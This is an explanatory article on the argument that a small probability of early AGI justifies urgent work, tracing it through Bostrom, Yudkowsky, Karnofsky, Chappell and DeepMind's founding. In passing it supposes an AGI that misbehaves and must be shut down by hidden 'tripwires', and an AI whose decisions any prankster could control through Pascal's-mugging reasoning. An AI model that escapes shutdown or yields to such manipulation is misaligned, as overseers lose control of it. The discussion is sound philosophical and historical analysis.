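# The argument that a small chance of early AGI justifies urgent work, and its part in founding AI labs

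## What the argument says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some founders, funders and employees of the companies trying to build it have relied on the argument that a small chance of AGI within five to ten years, say 1% or even 0.1%, is reason enough to start work at once, because so much depends on how its arrival goes. Versions of this argument appear in the history of the AI labs DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the argument comes from older philosophical work on small risks of enormous harm.

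Most people already reason this way about house fires. Few homeowners expect one, and they buy insurance anyway. In steps, the argument about AGI goes like this:

1. Nobody can reasonably put the probability of AGI within ten years near zero.
2. The stakes are very large. The world could end up far better or far worse depending on how AGI arrives.
3. Work done now could improve the outcome.
4. Few people are doing that work, so one more person or dollar adds a lot.
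5. Therefore the work should start now.

"The work" is vague, and people have filled it in with very different things, from writing papers on safety to building AGI themselves.

### AGI and timelines

Definitions of AGI vary, and step 1 is easier to accept on some than on others. In its 2018 Charter, a statement of its principles, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI models on tests that psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. Someone could give AGI by 2035 a 30% chance on one definition and 5% on another without contradicting themselves.

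A person's timeline is a set of probabilities for when AGI arrives, not one predicted year. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of a standing panel in April and May 2026. It used a strict definition of AGI, requiring a system on sale that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

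Multiplying through gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are rough because they combine medians of separate answers. The argument relies on the early end of this distribution rather than on a single expected date such as 2050. Someone with this timeline can think of AGI as a mid-century technology and still give it a one in five chance of arriving within 13 years. Having a short timeline here means taking seriously the possibility that AGI will arrive within five to ten years, even if the probability is low.

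In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to estimate, without looking at AI technology itself, how low the probability of early AGI could reasonably go. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who heard once a year how much effort had gone into the field and that AGI had not arrived. Each year counts as a trial. The person starts with some probability of success in the first year and lowers it after each failure. In a simple version of the rule, a first-year probability of 1/X becomes 1/(X + n) after n failed years.

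With X at 300, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 comes out at 4%. Counting researchers or computing power instead of calendar years raises it, because both have grown so fast. Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, and other choices he found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18%. (He meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.)

The rule can also be run backwards, from a probability of AGI by 2036 to the first-year probability it requires. Davidson thought it would be hard to justify a first-year probability below 1 in 3,000, and even that gives about 0.5% by 2036. To get down to 0.1%, someone in 1956 would have to start at around 1 in 16,000. That would mean thinking AGI was as likely to take more than 16,000 years as less, which would have been a strange thing to be confident about.

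Davidson set several of his inputs by intuition, though, and his method deliberately leaves out everything people have learned about how AI works. Someone who thinks they can tell that AGI is very far off can consistently give a lower probability, but it's hard to find anyone whose forecasts are reliable enough to justify that. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours of what five kinds of experts predict, concluded that the forecasts neither rule in nor rule out AGI arriving soon, which is enough for step 1.

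### A worked example

Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of winning $1,000 has an expected value of $10. Likewise, a measure with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives saves ten lives in expectation.

Here is the argument as a sum. **Every input is invented.** Say the chance of AGI within ten years is 1%. Say a research program costs $1 billion and, if AGI does come in that time, cuts the chance of a disaster that kills all 8 billion people by one percentage point, perhaps from 10% to 9%. Then the program saves

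0.01 × 0.01 × 8 billion = 800,000 lives in expectation,

at $1,250 each. If the chance of AGI is only 0.1%, it saves 80,000 lives at $12,500 each. Both are bargains. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of saving one life was $11.8 million in 2021, according to Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, and it would be odd to fund guardrails at that price and turn this down. So it hardly matters to the conclusion whether the chance of AGI is 1% or a tenth of that.

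The cost per life depends heavily on how much the program reduces risk. It is the budget divided by the product of three numbers: the chance of AGI, the reduction in risk if AGI comes, and the number of people. A tenfold error in any of them changes the answer tenfold. We know the number of people from censuses, and we can estimate the chance of AGI from surveys and priors like Davidson's, but the one-percentage-point reduction in risk has no source. The table shows how the cost per life rises as that reduction shrinks.

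| Chance of AGI in ten years | Cut in risk if AGI comes | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 8,000 | $125,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 800 | $1.25 million |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 80 | $12.5 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8 | $125 million |

At a 1% chance of AGI, the program has to cut the risk by only a little more than one in a million to be worth the money by the American standard. This low threshold arguably helps the argument, but nobody can tell a cut that small from no cut at all, or from an equally small rise. With probabilities this small, the reasoning also begins to resemble Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a tiny probability of a huge payoff seems to oblige someone to do something absurd.

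The calculation also omits factors that could raise or lower the program's estimated value. It doesn't count the help that research done now might still provide if AGI takes thirty years. But people working closer to AGI's arrival may know much better what to study. And if someone else would have done the same research anyway, the billion dollars bought less than it seems to have, which is why the argument includes step 4.

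Shulman and Thornley did this kind of calculation with real budgets. They asked whether the US government should spend up to $400 billion over a decade to reduce the risk of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, counting only American lives. They assumed the money would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That would save at least 181,500 Americans in expectation, at about $2.2 million per life, some 1,800 times the cost in the invented example. The benefit still exceeds the cost. Even using a low value of $7 million per life and a steep discount because the benefit comes later, they valued the gain at $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive in 2025.

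This helps with step 2. Much of the philosophical writing on extinction counts the vast number of people who might live in the future, and many readers stop agreeing at that point. Shulman and Thornley's result holds without counting those people, as long as the spending lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They defend that figure by picturing a huge set of worlds like ours and claiming that the spending would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it probably is, but the claim is a judgment, not a measurement. AI work accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost, so the result doesn't show whether AI spending alone would be justified.

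### Chappell's version

A recent explicit statement of the argument avoids the multiplication altogether. The philosopher Richard Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, posted on January 8, was writing to colleagues who wave AI risk away. His version concerns artificial superintelligence, usually taken to mean AI far more capable than people, which is a higher bar than AGI. Slightly compressed, it runs:

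1. Humanity will develop superintelligence sooner or later. We can't be confident that it is more than a decade away, and reasonable uncertainty allows at least a 1% chance within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would long survive it.
3. Even if progress is gradual, humanity could credibly lose control of its future bit by bit.
4. We should not neglect credible near-term risks of that kind. A 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology we can't be confident of surviving is enough to count as one.

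Chappell concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions, but he leaves open what form they should take. His fourth premise is that ignoring a risk is unreasonable once the risk is credible and bad enough. Because this is a threshold rather than an expected value calculation, Chappell doesn't have to invent a number for how much the work would help, but he also can't say how much work is enough.

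A commenter, fergusq, objected that the chance of superintelligence arriving in any given decade is far below 1%. Fergusq argued that today's language models are not evidence of a higher chance, because they lack abilities superintelligence would need, such as working out what they can't do and efficiently learning it. Chappell replied that a decade of startling progress, in which a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously, should be assigned a higher chance than an average decade. He also stressed that saying something has a credible chance of happening is very different from predicting it.

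In other words, fergusq has to be more than 99% sure that current methods lead nowhere near superintelligence. The recent record makes that confidence look unwarranted. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) revisits a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. Their median guess was that AI would first solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. That would not be superintelligence, but a field whose forecast may have been 28 years off cannot rule out superintelligence from current methods with 99% confidence.

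Another commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, objected that an estimate of a 2% chance of AGI within a decade is unfalsifiable. If the decade passes without AGI, the person who said 2% and the person who said 0.002% can both claim to have been right. Any single forecast of an unlikely event has this problem. Scoring the same forecasters on questions that resolve sooner, as Todd did, partly addresses it by indicating how much to trust them.

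fergusq's other objections seem stronger to me than the one about probability would suggest, if the aim is to defend all five steps.

According to fergusq, AI risk is not neglected now that large companies, some governments and many universities work on it, and nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that does not exist yet. The first objection applies to step 4 of the five-step argument and the second to step 3. Chappell's list has no counterpart to either step, and he replied that he didn't know enough about safety research to comment. His conclusion withstands these objections better than the five-step argument does, because it calls first for investigation, which is how anyone would find out whether the work helps.

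### Three conclusions

People have drawn at least three conclusions from the same small probability:

- Prepare for AGI and do safety research.
- Join or fund a lab that builds AGI.
- Try to build it first.

OpenAI's Charter committed it to doing the research needed to make AGI safe. The Charter also held that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities," because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

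The five steps support preparing for AGI fairly directly. Justifying building it requires a further premise, that a lab's presence at the frontier reduces the danger by more than its research adds to it. Justifying trying to build it first also requires that the winner would greatly influence what happens, and that this lab would use that influence better than the runner-up.

A safety program leaves the chance of AGI roughly unchanged, but a new lab may raise it, which can increase the expected death toll even if the lab's safety work succeeds. In the invented example, a 1% chance of AGI and a 10% chance of disaster if it comes give an expected toll of 8 million lives over the decade. Suppose a new lab's safety work lowers the chance of disaster to 9%, but its other research doubles the chance of AGI within the decade to 2%. The expected toll rises to 14.4 million. Some of those deaths would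 otherwise have come in later decades, and the calculation leaves out any good AGI might do, so it doesn't prove that founding the lab is a mistake.

### Two small probabilities

The chance that AGI comes soon is also easy to confuse with the chance that a given project succeeds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recalled in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that the founders felt the work was worth doing "even with a small chance of success." He was referring to OpenAI's odds, not to when AGI would arrive.

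The chance that AGI arrives soon can be much higher than the chance that a particular lab builds it first. If AGI within ten years were 50% likely and a hundred equally good labs were pursuing it, each would have a 0.5% chance of getting there first. A lone lab would have the same chance if AGI in that period were only 0.5% likely. With a hundred labs, any one founder probably has little effect on whether AGI arrives, so the argument for founding another lab depends on what else that lab would change. With only one, that lab may be the main reason AGI could come early.

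An investor cares about the project's chance of success multiplied by what success would pay. A safety researcher outside the labs can ignore the project's odds and consider only the chance that somebody builds AGI and the chance that the research helps if they do.

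## Small probabilities and very large stakes before the labs, 2003 to 2013

Step 2 of the argument, that the stakes are very large, draws heavily on *Astronomical Waste*, a seven-page paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003). Bostrom started from the fact that stars are burning while nobody uses their energy, and asked how many people that energy could support.

Bostrom estimated how many lives are lost by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of about 10¹³ stars that includes our own galaxy. Computers around each star, built with technology that engineers have at least outlined, could perform 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. If each of them lives for a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ for each second. For readers who doubt that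 a simulation can be a person, Bostrom also gave a lower figure, based on ten billion biological humans around each star. Each second of delay then still means more than ten trillion fewer lives.

Bostrom thought this argument favored preventing extinction over developing technology as fast as possible, though it seems to support speed. Extinction would lose the whole future, while delay would lose only a small part of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing people do now is likely to delay expansion by more than a few decades. If the usable future lasts a billion years, cutting the chance of losing it by one percentage point is worth 1% of that time, which is as much as avoiding ten million years of delay. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should "minimize existential risk," meaning the risk of an outcome that wipes out intelligent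 life from Earth or permanently and drastically limits what it can become.

The number of lives doesn't affect this comparison between safety and speed, because it multiplies both sides. Safety comes out ahead of speed whether the supercluster could hold 10²³ people or 10³⁸. The number does matter in comparing work to prevent extinction with, say, buying malaria nets, and the result of that comparison depends on counting people who don't exist yet.

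Bostrom also considered someone who cares only about people who are alive now or will exist anyway. For that person, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives, which is terrible but roughly comparable to poverty, hunger and disease. It would be far worse if some people now alive could otherwise live long enough to share in the expansion, perhaps because medicine halts aging. Because technological forecasts have such a poor record, he thought it unwarranted to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs in our time below "say, 1%." Even a 1% chance of such a large benefit could have an astronomical expected value.

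That is close to step 1 of the argument about AGI, although Bostrom was thinking of a lifetime rather than ten years. It also restores some of the importance of speed. People die while waiting for a cure for aging, so someone with this view has a reason to want advanced technology soon as well as safely.

### Starting before anyone knows the date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded a small nonprofit called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, argued for putting AI at the center of this. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), a short statement of the institute's case by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins with the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 proposal that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. They would then spot further improvements and quickly leave human intelligence far behind. If Good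 was right, the builders of the first such machine may not get a second try, so somebody has to work out how to make it safe before it exists.

Yudkowsky (2008), in the book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, argued that nobody should count on much warning, because people rarely saw past technological revolutions coming, and that the mathematics of safe AI would take years to develop. This argument for starting early doesn't depend on a predicted date. When the mathematician John Baez asked him about timescales in an interview, Yudkowsky answered that he had no logical way of knowing and was reluctant to make something up. He did give Baez criteria for choosing a problem, which are close to steps 2 to 4: the problem should matter enormously, it could turn out very differently depending on what people do, there should be some way to influence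 it, and hardly anyone else should be working on it.

Step 3 is the weak point, because without knowing when AGI will come, nobody can know whether work done now will still be useful then. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, discussed this problem with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute (GiveWell, 2011). Tallinn wanted more research on "tripwires," hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AGI if it misbehaved. He conceded that there was an "unknown gap" between the present and when anyone might need them. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue. Some of the institute's work reminded him of trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use.

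### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying small probabilities by numbers like 10³⁸ can go badly wrong, a problem Yudkowsky named in his October 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*. Blaise Pascal had argued in the seventeenth century that people should bet on God, since even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite loss. A standard objection is that many gods are possible, with opposite demands, so the infinite rewards cancel out. Yudkowsky's post reaches a similar result with finite numbers, where it is much harder to argue that the rewards cancel out.

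A stranger demands five dollars. If you refuse, he says, he will use magic powers from outside our simulated universe to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a way of writing huge numbers briefly:

- 3↑3 is 3³, or 27.
- 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, about 7.6 trillion.
- 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) about 7.6 trillion layers high.
- 3↑↑↑↑3 is incomparably larger again.

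The stranger is almost certainly lying, but one formal version of Occam's razor still gives his story some probability. Under this rule, the probability of a hypothesis before any evidence depends on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the probability. Short programs can describe enormous numbers, so adding one more arrow to the threat lengthens the program by only a few bits. The story becomes somewhat less likely, while the number of victims grows beyond comprehension. Yudkowsky imagined a probability written as a decimal point, as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that probability still gives roughly 3↑↑↑↑3, so anyone who maximizes expected value by this rule has to pay the stranger.

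People laugh and keep their five dollars, but Yudkowsky worried about an AI that would do the calculation and let any prankster who named a big enough number control its decisions. He wouldn't have paid either ("I'd sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'"), but he admitted he had no satisfactory solution.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue that uses smaller numbers and makes it easier to see where the victim goes wrong. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for ten times its value tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 1,000. So the mugger offers 2,000 times the value, or 20,000 livres. Pascal sensibly answers that this offer is less believable, because he doubts the mugger has that much money.

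The mugger then claims to have magic powers that let him grant any finite number of happy days. Pascal puts the probability of this at one in a quadrillion, and the probability that the mugger has the powers and will also keep any promise, however large, at one in 10 quadrillion. Pascal values the money in his wallet at one happy day, so a promise of 10 quadrillion extra days would make the trade fair. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, which is worth 100 days in expectation. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

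Pascal lost the argument when he gave the same probability to every promise the mugger might make. If he had kept to his earlier answer and lowered the probability at least as fast as the promise grew, no promise would have been worth more than the wallet. This reply is harder to defend in Yudkowsky's version, because a standard rule for setting probabilities doesn't lower them fast enough.

Commenters on *Pascal's Mugging* tried other ways out. One objected that the stranger might just as well kill people because you paid, so the possibilities cancel. Another replied that people are true to their word more often than chance, and with so many lives at stake even a slight difference is enough. The economist Robin Hanson proposed that the number of people a stranger claims he can hurt should weaken the link between his claim and what happens to them. Others developed this into a penalty. Hardly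 anyone can be in a position to decide the fate of 3↑↑↑↑3 people, so the chance that you have met such a person shrinks in proportion to the number. This stops the mugger, but it would also count against Bostrom's 2003 argument, in which people alive today may decide the fate of 10³⁸ lives a century. (Some philosophers would ignore tiny probabilities altogether, or limit how much any outcome can be worth, and both proposals have costs of their own.)

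### Why 1% is unlike the mugger's odds

Yudkowsky has consistently denied that the case for AI work depends on a small probability of a very large payoff. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), he wrote that people who organize their lives around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff are "almost certainly doomed in practice." He made an exception for people who have underestimated their chances.

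His example was the physicist Enrico Fermi in 1939. Leo Szilard, who already saw that a nuclear chain reaction might make a bomb possible, wanted Fermi to take the matter seriously, but Fermi called it a remote possibility. Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

Yudkowsky's own figure for AI was in the same range. In a 2011 exchange that readers of the forum LessWrong discussed in *What To Do*, he put the chance of badly made AI wiping out humanity at easily more than 10%. He said that a good argument for a figure under 1% would lead him to drop AI and turn to other neglected risks, such as nanotechnology. This is a stricter standard than the argument about AGI uses, though the two figures measure different things. His was the chance that AI would ever cause extinction, and a 1%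 chance of AGI within ten years is compatible with a much larger chance of eventual disaster. But his standard would not support work on AI by someone who thinks the total risk is 0.1%.

He gave two reasons for not arguing from tiny probabilities. The first was that some ways to reduce extinction risk have a moderate chance of working, and these should get the money first. The second was that people whose argument succeeds however small the probability have no reason to care what the facts are.

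Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion is 100 trillion times smaller than 1%. Surgeons warn patients about a 1% chance of death, and patients sometimes refuse the operation because of it. Evidence can also move a 1% estimate up or down, and if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way, it is still a number people know how to think about. People can't reason about the mugger's odds in this way. The journalist Dylan Matthews complained in 2015 that donors to AI risk charities would need to distinguish a 10⁻¹⁷ reduction in risk from one many orders of magnitude smaller. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), agreed that such an argument is very shaky, but replied that the AI risk movement does not depend on it and does not use it very often.

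But Karnofsky reported in 2012 that the Singularity Institute's supporters commonly told him it would be a good investment even at a tiny probability of success.

A single project's chance of preventing a disaster is much smaller than 1%. If AGI has a 1% chance of coming soon, and the project would cut the risk of disaster by one in a million if it did, the project has a one in 100 million chance of preventing the disaster. That is still 100 million times the probability Pascal gave the mugger. But nobody measured the one in a million, and Karnofsky questioned whether unmeasured numbers should be multiplied at all.

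### Karnofsky on rough estimates

Karnofsky objected to donors who multiply a string of guesses and give to whichever charity gets the highest number. In his 2011 GiveWell essay, *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)*, he imagines someone who can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but who also makes a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. A donor who took that guess literally would fund the research and let the child drown.

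Websites that rank things correct for this by giving less weight to averages based on few reviews. A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate in effect gave every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with one real five-star review therefore scored only 3.78, while a beer with a hundred scored 4.88.

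For charities, Karnofsky proposed starting from a prior, meaning what you would expect such a project to achieve before seeing the estimate, and treating the estimate as a noisy measurement. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. If the prior and the error both follow normal (bell-shaped) curves, the adjusted value is an average of the two, with each weighted by one over its variance (the square of its standard deviation):

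adjusted value = (prior mean ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

Suppose the prior has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates that a project is worth 1,000, with an error whose standard deviation is also 1,000. The prior gets a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of one millionth. The adjusted value is (1 + 0.001) ÷ 1.000001, or about 1.001, which is only 0.1 percent above the prior mean. The table shows the results for smaller errors with the same prior.

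| Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.001 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 500.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.9 |

The mugger's claim fares worst. In Karnofsky's example, the prior mean is 0 and a claim of size X comes with an error of size X, so its adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1). For large claims this is just under 1/X, so a threat to hurt 100 people deserves less weight than a threat to hurt one.

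Two invented projects illustrate the adjustment. The first is worth a million units if AGI arrives within ten years, and someone guesses that the chance is 0.1%. That makes 1,000 units, but the true figure could easily be zero or twice as much, so the adjusted value is 1.001. The second is worth 1,000 units if an event occurs whose chance, estimated from long records, is 1%, give or take a hundredth of a percentage point. That makes 10 units with an error of 0.1, and the adjusted value is 9.9. The first project looked a hundred times as valuable as the second before the adjustment, but is worth only about a tenth as much after it. Karnofsky warned that cutting a rough estimate to 1% or 10% of its value to be safe is no substitute for the adjustment, because the cut may be far too small.

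Richard Chappell liked the method, and wrote in *Error-Adjusted Expected Value* (2011) that he had always been suspicious of treating a rough guess that some frightening future technology will destroy the world like the well-established odds of an asteroid strike. His 2026 argument for AI safety, perhaps deliberately, does not multiply a probability by the stakes.

### What the critics answered

The results in these examples depend mostly on the prior. In the third row of the table, the adjustment cuts an estimate that is accurate to within about 1% by 99%, because a value of 1,000 is practically impossible under a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. If some projects are a thousand times better than others, the curve is wrong. Karnofsky said that the same method works on logarithms, which suit quantities that vary by factors of ten. The result is then quite different. If a typical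 project is worth 1, one standard deviation is a factor of ten, and the estimate of 1,000 has an error of the same size, the adjusted middle value is about 32.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded the charity group Giving What We Can, agreed in the comments on the GiveWell post that people should adjust their estimates, but he denied that either kind of curve is right for Pascal's mugging. Karnofsky thought the curves were better approximations than Ord did, and that most of his own argument didn't depend on them. Other critics pointed out that the mugging already includes a prior that leaves too much probability on enormous payoffs, so replacing it with a bell curve assumes the problem away. This objection seems right if Karnofsky's argument is taken as an answer to Yudkowsky's puzzle. But a donor with an ordinary rough estimate still has to decide how much to trust it, and the objection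 doesn't undermine Karnofsky's advice to trust it less when the error is large.

It is hard to say how much less. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discusses a related problem, that someone who picks the highest of many noisy estimates will tend to pick one that is too high. It criticizes corrections like Karnofsky's as a solution because they require a prior that nobody knows how to choose. Karnofsky had himself admitted that he couldn't usefully say what the right prior for charity was. He used the formula mainly to justify his preference for strong evidence and for conclusions that several independent lines of argument support.

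The adjustment also doesn't have to lower the probability of AGI, because it moves a guess toward the prior, which may be higher. If Davidson's later work on priors is roughly right, a casual guess of 0.1% for AGI within some period should rise, since he found it hard to arrive at a prior that low. The skeptical prior applies to step 3, the claim that the work helps, because people have long experience of charitable projects that achieve less than their founders hoped.

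In 2013 a long reply titled *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* appeared on LessWrong. Karnofsky answered that he had never thought the adjustment defeated the case for such charity. He wrote that the possibility of a vast gain neither disqualifies a project nor shows that it is a good one.

In the comments in 2011, Amodei accepted expected value as a goal but thought that writing out the probabilities and payoffs usually misleads people, like trying to explain World War II by simulating every elementary particle on Earth. To him, most of the extreme technologies people worried about seemed poorly understood and relatively far off. Before calculating whether working on them was cost-effective, he wanted to know whether anyone could do anything about them yet. The existential risks he took seriously at the time were mainly asteroid impacts and nuclear war.

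### The review of the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky never dismissed AI risk. In a 2010 GiveWell post, he wrote that AI had "enormous risks and upsides," and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he didn't think the Singularity Institute was a good place to send money, and in May 2012 he explained why at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*.

The institute hoped to develop a theory of "Friendly" AI, so that the first AGI would have goals in keeping with what humans want. Karnofsky had three main objections:

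1. Even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people checked the theory and found no mistake, he thought that switching on an all-powerful AGI built from it would end in disaster more than 90% of the time. Complex plans that nobody can test first usually fail.
2. The institute assumed that an AGI would be an agent, which acts to achieve its goals. Karnofsky expected a tool, like Google Maps, which works out the best route and shows it to the user. A tool would be much safer, and could help people work out how to build anything more ambitious.
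3. The institute's scenario required a sudden jump to AGI. If progress came through many specialized tools instead, they would change the world so much that theories from 2012 would probably be irrelevant.

He also rejected what he called the "But if there's even a chance" argument as a form of Pascal's mugging, and said the institute's most prominent people rejected it too. His other objections make the argument weaker than the mugger's in one way. Pascal knew that the magic he was offered would be good for him, whereas Karnofsky thought the institute would most likely have no effect on the risk of extinction, and that any effect it did have would be to raise it. Because he thought harm was likelier than benefit, a tiny chance of helping gave him no reason to donate.

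Karnofsky, the best-known skeptic of the time, listed the possibility that AGI was too far off to matter among several further doubts. He said that if these were the only objections, he would find the institute's scenario likely enough to warrant investment. He mainly wanted better reasons to think that the institute's work would help.

He complained that the organization had few impressive endorsements and few ways to tell whether it was succeeding, and that it had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080.

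Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's executive director six months earlier, said that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but never clearly answered by the institute in writing. In the comments on Karnofsky's post he listed what had changed since September 2011, including a strategic plan, a donor database, proper expense tracking and several people watching the bank accounts. He noted that all of this came straight out of *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*. He said he had felt uncomfortable asking anyone to donate when he first interned there in 2011, but no longer did.

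Yudkowsky answered the point about tools in June, and Muehlhauser's fuller *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* followed in July. Karnofsky was not persuaded and guessed that some of their remaining disagreement came from deep differences in worldview related to Pascal's mugging. He still called reducing the risk of global catastrophes a promising cause and planned to investigate it further. A few years later, as a funder deciding how much to spend on the problem, he was forecasting AI timelines himself.

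## DeepMind: a founder's forecast and a hard sale to investors, 2009 to 2014

Shane Legg was looking for money to build AGI while Karnofsky was asking whether anyone could usefully prepare for it. Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and was studying theoretical neuroscience at University College London (UCL). In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis, a game designer turned neuroscientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis since their school days. Legg reviewed his AGI forecasts on his blog every year, so there is a record of what he expected before he needed to persuade investors.

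### Legg's dates

For ten years Legg had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. In December 2009, in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), he replaced the single year with a spread of probabilities over many years. The most likely year was still 2025, but the average was 2028 because he gave some weight to the 2030s. He was 90% sure that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

Legg started from computing power. The fastest supercomputers were on course for about 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030, so he thought hardware would probably stop being the obstacle. For the algorithms, he looked to the brain for hints. Neuroscientists told him they already had a good idea of how it does reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. The cortex was much harder to understand, and he expected no useful help from people studying it for at least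 five years. He guessed that machine learning would produce a substitute within ten years, and his forecast depends heavily on that guess.

Legg later described his curve as log-normal, meaning it rises fairly steeply and then trails off into later years. A log-normal curve that starts in 2010 and matches his most likely year and his average puts 6 or 7% of the probability before 2020 and half before about 2027.

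Legg gave different figures in 2011, when Alexander Kruel was interviewing experts about AI for the forum LessWrong. Kruel asked them for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, assuming no catastrophe halted progress. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. The median answers across the series were 2025, 2035 and 2070, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, so his dates were earlier than the group's, but not drastically.

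In 2011, Legg gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving within seven years and a 50% chance within 17. A straight line between those two points gives just over 20% within ten years. That is about three times the chance his 2009 blog forecast gave to its first ten years, though the 50% date had hardly moved. The increase came mostly from a wider spread. In 2009 he had been nearly certain of AGI by 2036, while in 2011 he left a 10% chance that it would take until after 2050. Widening a forecast around the same midpoint adds probability to the early years as well as the late ones.

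In the comments on the 2009 post, Carl Shulman objected to the narrow spread of Legg's forecast. He argued that people who knew as much as Legg made quite different predictions, so Legg needed a good explanation of why they were wrong to justify 90% confidence in an 18-year window. Legg replied that very few people followed both neuroscience and AGI, and that the ones he had asked mostly agreed with him, though he admitted they might not be a fair sample. Shulman named one expert in both AI and neuroscience, Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, who disagreed very strongly, and Legg replied that he hoped Tenenbaum was right.

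Doubts like Shulman's can be a reason to worry more about early AGI. Someone who becomes less sure of a date 17 years away, without moving it later, should think early arrival more likely.

By Legg's figures, AGI had between a 6% and a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, and about an even chance within twenty. Anyone who believed them didn't need an argument about 1% chances. But Legg expected only modest progress in the first ten years. In January 2010, in *The Teenies* (Legg, 2010), he predicted that more groups would start AGI projects, particularly from 2015, and that some would build small AGIs able to learn interesting things but "nowhere near human level intelligence." He thought the decade would lay the foundations for more important things later.

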